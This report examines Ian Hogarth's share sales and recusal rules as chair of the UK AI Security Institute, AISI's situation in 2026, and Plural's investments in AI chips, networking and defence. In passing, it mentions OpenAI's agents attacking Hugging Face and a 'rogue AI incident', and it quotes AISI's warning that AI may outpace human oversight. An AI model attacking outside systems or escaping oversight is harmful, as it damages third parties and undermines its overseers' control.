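Hogarth came to the job with shares in companies he would be testing. He agreed rules with the permanent secretary, the most senior official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and they took effect on his appointment. The main terms are in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, last updated in February 2025.

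Four of Hogarth's holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic; Conjecture, an alignment start-up; Lakera, which sells security software for AI systems; and Stability AI, which makes image and language models. He sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company that DSIT had judged out of scope. That was sensible, since Faculty was one of the Taskforce's partner organisations by October 2023.

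He kept the Stability AI shares but arranged to receive no personal financial gain from them. DSIT did not explain the arrangements. They might send any proceeds to charity, but that is a guess.

Shares in a private company take time to sell, and their value could have jumped while Hogarth was in office. The agreement therefore fixed the sale price at the June 2023 value, whatever the shares were worth on the day of the sale.

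Suppose, for illustration, that Hogarth owned 1,000 shares in an AI company, worth £100 each when he became chair, and sold them six months later at £180 each. Under the agreement he would get £100,000 instead of the £180,000 from an ordinary sale, and the £80,000 gain would go to somebody else, presumably the buyer. He would still get £100,000 if AISI had published a glowing evaluation of the company in the meantime. He would keep any gain from before June 2023, which nothing he did as chair could have affected.

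Taken literally, the rule would also protect him from a loss. If the hypothetical shares fell to £60 each, he would be owed £100,000 for shares worth £60,000, assuming a buyer agreed to pay that. DSIT said only that the rule was meant to remove gains, and did not publish the sale dates, buyers or valuations. Private companies have no daily share price, so somebody had to estimate the June 2023 values.

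While in office, Hogarth also had to recuse himself whenever the government was buying from a company in which he had a financial interest. He could not share non-public information from the job with his outside interests.

Those outside interests were substantial, because he remained a general partner at Plural throughout. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies "directly within scope" of AISI. This plainly covers companies that build frontier models. Because of the word "directly", it probably doesn't cover companies that sell equipment to AI data centres, though they may do very well if governments let the race continue. The register lists Hogarth as a director of Oriole Networks, which makes optical networking for such data centres.

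The ban on sharing information has a similar gap. Hogarth could obey it and still know, earlier than other investors, roughly how fast AI was improving at biology or hacking. He couldn't forget that when he considered a drug company or a cyber start-up for Plural. There is no evidence that he exploited this knowledge, but the public would have trouble finding out whether he did, because DSIT did not publish a record of when he recused himself.

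A stricter government would have made Hogarth choose between the two jobs. It might then have lost him, since most people who understood the AI companies in 2023 had ties to them, and a ten-day-a-year post can't replace a career. The issue came up again in September 2026 over Matt Clifford, who had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. Clifford took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to manage through recusal. Hogarth's case was milder because he had sold his Anthropic shares.

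### Is Hogarth still chair?

Hogarth is probably no longer chair of the AI Security Institute, but the official sources conflict. DSIT's register lists three consecutive terms for him, from June 2023 to 11 December 2024, then two months to 9 February 2025, and then ten months to 9 December 2025. On 18 December 2025, Murray listed him among appointments "that have now ended". Six months later, the institute still named "our Chair Ian Hogarth" on its website.

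Hogarth could have been reappointed after Murray's answer. The government had renewed his term twice before, once for only two months. But it doesn't appear to have announced a fourth term or a successor. Its announcement of Leung's appointment as vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), doesn't mention a chair.

The answer to Parliament is the better evidence, because it matches an end date that DSIT had published ten months earlier and because AISI is slow to update its website. At the end of November 2026 the site still placed AISI inside DSIT, a department that no longer existed. So Hogarth was chair until 9 December 2025, and the evidence that he has been chair since is no stronger than an old web page.

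### AISI in late 2026

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished DSIT in 2026 and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, under the AI minister Kanishka Narayan. Henry de Zoete, who had helped conceive AISI while advising Sunak, became its director in August. Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, expected AISI's move to make de Zoete more influential than his predecessors. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned to GCHQ, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Leung gave up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser when she became vice-chair.

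On 29 November de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, gave a warning in keeping with Hogarth's essay. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

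Burnham responded with four principles. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check developers' work, possibly from inside the labs. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. He wants other countries to agree to these principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Budget also provided £500 million for a package that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government didn't say how much of this AISI would get.

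Britain now has a well-staffed testing body and a prime minister who takes its warnings seriously, but the country still can't make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called AISI highly effective but pointed out that it relies on the labs' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. In September 2026 the White House asked the labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but a company could easily release a model in that time without British testers seeing it.

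Onwurah had already asked ministers that month whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the labs were themselves asking for intervention. For the moment, though, he was asking companies to be transparent and offering AISI's help with evaluation.

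Parliament could solve part of the problem by requiring testing before anyone sells a frontier model in Britain. Such a law would deal with a company that didn't want to cooperate. It would help less when Washington and London disagreed, because an American company caught between them might delay its British launch. AISI could also lose some of the information it gets informally, such as how companies develop their models, which is harder to require by law than a test. But voluntary access is most useful when a company has nothing to hide, and a regulator mainly needs legal powers for companies that do.

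Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help set requirements for British firms that evaluate AI, and to research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. That would give AISI useful work during another 17-day gap, though its researchers still couldn't assess the models they hadn't seen.

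## Plural's AI investments and its partners' views, 2022 to 2026

Plural grew fast while Hogarth was in office. In January 2024 it announced a second fund of €400 million. By then it had backed 26 companies in six countries, and AI was its largest sector, at 31 per cent of its investments, according to EU-Startups. Later accounts put the second fund at €500 million, perhaps because more money came in after the announcement.

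About two-thirds of the €1 billion that Plural raised in November 2026 is for new early-stage investments. The rest goes into a separate "opportunities" fund, which will buy more shares in companies Plural already backs. Dina reported that Tamkivi expects 25 to 35 new investments, compared with 31 from the first fund. So Plural will mostly make larger investments, because hardware is expensive. Tamkivi said a software start-up can often prove its idea with €1.5 million, but a fusion, hypersonics or chip company may need well over $20 million to reach its first milestone.

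University endowments and foundations in Europe and America supply the largest share of Plural's capital, as Butcher (2026) reported in *Plural confirms the rumours of a new €1bn fund*. Roughly half of the €1 billion fund came from European investors, whom Plural sought out because it wants its returns to go to European pensions, universities and endowments.

The partnership has grown to six. Carina Namih, who co-founded the biotechnology company HelixNano, joined in March 2023. Pierre-Dimitri Gore-Coty, a former Uber executive, joined full-time in October 2025 (Stanislavova, 2026, *Estonia’s Plural Raises €1B to Back European Deep Tech*). Plural opened a Paris office around the same time.

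In February 2025 Plural put its British management company under a new Estonian parent, AS Plural Estonia. Hogarth and Hinrikus had each controlled 20 per cent of the British company. Plural said it wanted to "maximise operational efficiencies and flexibility" and would keep its British operations, according to City AM's *AI Security Institute chair moves investment firm away from UK*. City AM linked the story to fears of a British "exit tax" on people who move abroad, but Plural had restructured months before those fears made the news. By late 2026 Estonia licensed and regulated Plural's funds and half the team worked there, so the official reason is plausible, if vague.

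### Software and defence companies

Several of Plural's AI companies each sell software for a specific task. Hogarth led the investment in Unitary, which uses AI to detect harmful content on online platforms, according to Slush. Robin AI, another early investment, made an assistant for legal teams. Validio's software checks the quality of the data companies rely on.

Robin AI failed to raise a new funding round in 2025 and was looking for a buyer by the end of the year. City AM still listed it among Plural's holdings at about that time. The portfolio list in Young's *Plural raises €1bn to back Europe's frontier technology founders* (2026) includes Validio but neither Robin AI nor Unitary. We can't infer much from Unitary's absence, because Young names 24 companies and Plural's first fund alone backed 31.

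Orbital is harder to classify. Its model, Orb, simulates how atoms behave in a material and can handle 100,000 of them on a single chip. This is narrow scientific AI, much like the AlphaFold system that Hogarth praised in 2023, but Orbital's first product is a cooling fluid for AI data centres. Hogarth wrote in *Why I invested in Orbital* that heat was becoming "a hard constraint on the entire industry's ability to scale". Plural led the company's $50 million funding round to help remove that constraint.

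Plural's largest military AI company is Helsing, which began with software for armed forces and now also makes attack drones. *Plural raises $1.1B for Europe's next moonshots* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that Helioui was an early backer of Helsing and that having an office in Tallinn helped push Plural towards defence. Helsing raised $1.8 billion in July 2026. Plural has also invested in Hypersonica, which is developing hypersonic missiles, and Frankenburg Technologies, a defence start-up in Tallinn.

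### Oriole and the limits of a faster network

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. In many clusters the data travels as electricity through copper wires and may pass through as many as nine switches. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, which can take up 90 per cent of training time for the largest models, according to Kahn's *Investors pour into photonics startups to stop data centers from hogging energy* (2024).

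Oriole Networks, a company spun out of University College London in 2023, wants to use light to connect every chip in a cluster to every other chip. Optical fibre carries more data than copper and loses less energy as heat. Oriole also plans to remove the electrical switches and use a central controller to control which data moves between which chips, and when.

The company's estimates of the benefit vary a lot. Hogarth wrote in *Why we invested in Oriole* that, based on the founders' simulations, developers could train a model like GPT-4 up to 10 times faster. Plural's *Oriole Networks* page gives a figure of up to 100 times.

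The higher figure is difficult to reconcile with the 90 per cent. If a training run takes 100 days and the chips spend 90 of them waiting, a perfect network would leave 10 days of computing, making the run 10 times faster. For the run to be 100 times faster, the chips would have to spend 99 of the 100 days waiting, since a better network doesn't make them calculate any faster. If they wait only half the time, a perfect network can at most double the speed.

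Plural led Oriole's $22 million round in 2024. Hogarth became a director that August, while he was chair of the AI Safety Institute. Oriole was still in the portfolio in November 2026.

### What OLIX makes

OLIX, a London company called Flux Computing until January 2026, designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model. The UK Government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* confirms this. Butcher wrongly described OLIX as a maker of satellite components.

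The sources also differ on how OLIX uses light. In *Why we invested in OLIX*, Hinrikus described an "optical digital processor", which sounds like a chip that calculates with light. OLIX's August 2026 statement, reproduced in TelecomTV's *OLIX raises $312m at a $3.3bn valuation and appoints Professor Nick McKeown*, mentions light only for moving data between chips. Either the design changed or Hinrikus used the term loosely. The August statement is probably the better guide, since it describes the first product in some detail.

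That product, the DX-1, is for the stage of inference in which a model generates its answer, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights and stored data about the preceding text, so slow memory can delay a fast processor. Graphics chips, which run most AI today, keep much of this data in separate memory that holds a lot but takes longer to read.

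The DX-1 uses SRAM, a faster kind of memory built into the chip. One chip has too little SRAM for a large model, so OLIX splits the model across many chips, each handling one part, as on a production line. Data has to move constantly between the chips, and OLIX sends it as light. Its optical links use many slower channels, whereas most use a few very fast ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Netflix co-founder backs $312M round for optical inference appliance maker Olix* (2026).

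OLIX says the DX-1 will produce over 10,000 tokens a second for each user of a model with 100 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. It plans to deliver the chip to its first customers by the second half of 2027, so nobody outside the company can test the speed claim yet. The $312 million round in August valued OLIX at $3.3 billion, more than triple its February value, according to Dina's *A 25-year-old’s UK chip startup Olix triples to $3.3bn* (2026). Plural had invested before February and bought more shares in the February and August rounds.

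Plural has also backed Callosum, which makes software for running several AI models across different makers' chips. Startup Mag (2026) reported that Plural led Callosum's £7.5 million round in early 2026. Plural also joined a later $100 million round led by the venture firm Atomico, according to AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer*. Hogarth wrote in *Why we invested in Callosum* that when AI operates a computer by itself, Callosum's system is twice as accurate and seven times as fast as one whose chips are all identical, but he didn't describe the test.

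### What the partners have said about AI

**Gore-Coty** has given the fullest account of where he expects AI to make money. He told Butcher that Europe's first trillion-dollar technology company "will probably come from where AI meets the physical world". He said Europe is strong in compute, energy and the industries that AI will transform, though it may not have the leading model developers. His examples included robotics, optical networking and companies tackling "the power problem AI has created". Plural's portfolio includes Proxima Fusion, a German company that is meant to help with that problem but has not yet built a power plant.

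Gore-Coty overstates Europe's strength in compute. Hogarth wrote that same year that NVIDIA, Google and Huawei dominate AI computing, and none of them is European. Gore-Coty is right that Europe has good research in chips and optics, but OLIX still has to turn that research into a product.

Gore-Coty doesn't think the demand for these technologies is a bubble. He expects some overvalued companies and failures, and says robotics is progressing more slowly than the headlines suggest. But he thinks Europe will still need defence, affordable energy, manufacturing and AI if markets fall. He's probably right, but investors can lose money even when demand is real. Kahn recalled that investors put a lot of money into optical networking during the first internet boom. The internet kept growing, but most of those investments failed because the parts were expensive and unreliable. Oriole's chief executive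 says the supply chain is much better now.

**Hinrikus** has written mostly about compute. In his OLIX post he argued that "the world needs vastly more compute" and that Europe could win a real place in the market because of its long experience in optics and precision engineering. The post doesn't discuss AI risk. He told Reuters that Plural would look at AI infrastructure, including chip plants, as well as robotics and defence.

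**Helioui** talks about founders and capital. He told TechCrunch that some of the companies Plural backs may need a couple hundred million to get started, and that experienced founders with expensive plans are no longer rare in Europe. Despite his connection to Helsing, he seems to have said little in public about how much autonomy weapons should have.

**Namih** complained in 2026 that Europe had funded its best ideas "in small instalments". This is an argument for larger European investments and has little to do with AI in particular. In 2024 she listed "making the internet safer" among the problems Plural's founders were working on. She has said little else on record about AI risk.

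Tamkivi has mostly explained the fund's economics. He thinks only a few European cities, including London, Paris and Tallinn, can support the large early funding rounds that hardware companies need. He has said little publicly about AI risk.

**Hogarth** has changed his emphasis since 2023. In *How can Europe build its first trillion dollar start-up?* (2024), he pointed out that London's DeepMind had started the global race to build AGI, and asked how Europe had lost its lead. Nineteen months earlier, he had wanted that race to slow down. His Callosum post is about who controls compute. He hopes the company will strengthen "European semiconductor sovereignty", Europe's ability to make and control its own chips.

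So the warnings in the April 2023 essay appear to be Hogarth's own. There is no sign that Plural adopted them as a firm.

### Do the investments fit Hogarth's call to slow down?

Unitary, Robin AI and Validio easily fit Hogarth's 2023 promise to stop funding the AGI race. Plural also doesn't appear to have backed any frontier model developer. Young's list includes none, and although it is incomplete, Plural would have had little reason to leave out such a prominent investment. Orb is a foundation model, but only for materials.

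Oriole is the hardest investment to defend. About a year and a half after signing the pause letter, Hogarth recommended its network because it could make training a model like GPT-4 ten times faster. In his post, he cites his 2018 writing on DeepMind but not the 2023 essay. If the network works, the companies he criticised could train larger models in the same time, or the same models for less money.

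OLIX's chips run models instead of training them, but faster inference can still speed up AI development because AI companies also run models to generate training data and do research on the next model. The focus on inference therefore may not make OLIX safer. OLIX says that cheaper AI matters less than unlocking "far more powerful models in the future".

OLIX and Callosum could also make AI harder to regulate. The chip controls that Hogarth proposed in 2023 are easier to enforce when a few companies make the chips using a few scarce components. Hinrikus praised OLIX for avoiding those components, including high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced silicon. Callosum would make it easier for developers to switch away from NVIDIA. Britain could still control OLIX's exports, but companies elsewhere may copy the design if it works.

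The big developers will probably get faster networks whether or not Hogarth invests. In the same week as Oriole's $22 million round, an American competitor, Lightmatter, announced that it had raised $400 million. One could defend Plural's investment on the grounds that it makes little difference, but most participants in a race can make that argument, and Hogarth didn't accept similar reasoning from the AI companies.

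Hogarth defended Oriole partly on climate grounds, writing that if society continues to scale up AI, it urgently needs to reduce the resulting carbon emissions. A more efficient network would use less energy for the same training run. But developers may spend the money they save on a bigger run, which would speed up the AI race without guaranteeing that emissions fall.

Sovereignty is a better argument, because Britain can't do much to slow American companies if it depends on them for everything. Narayan, the AI minister, made this case when the government invested in OLIX, saying that "countries that build chips will build leverage". The government's Sovereign AI fund has also invested in Callosum. Narayan is responsible for the AI Security Institute too, so the British state, much like Hogarth, is backing both AI companies and AI safety work. But leverage only slows the race if Britain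 uses it for that, and neither Narayan's statement nor Hogarth's investment posts include such a proposal.

Someone can consistently want a legal limit on frontier training and invest in chips until there is one. A chip company could do well under such a limit by running existing models more cheaply. But Oriole's main selling point is faster training, so strict limits like those Hogarth proposed in 2023 would probably hurt its business and lose Plural money. Hogarth's recusal agreement did not remove this financial interest, since he led the Oriole investment himself.

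A drone doesn't need general intelligence to find its target, and a country can limit the training of frontier models while still arming itself. Hypersonica's missiles have even less to do with the AGI race. In *Why I invested in Hypersonica*, Hogarth presents them as a first step towards other uses of hypersonic flight, such as faster passenger travel. Plural launched a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the case for European defence was strong.

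But in 2018 Hogarth had named autonomous weapons as one reason states would compete over AI, and Helsing is part of that competition. The more an army relies on AI, the less willing its government may be to accept limits that an enemy could ignore. Helsing's link to frontier AI is weaker than Oriole's, because it depends on how governments react, and Europe would have had reason to buy drones from someone even without Plural's investment.
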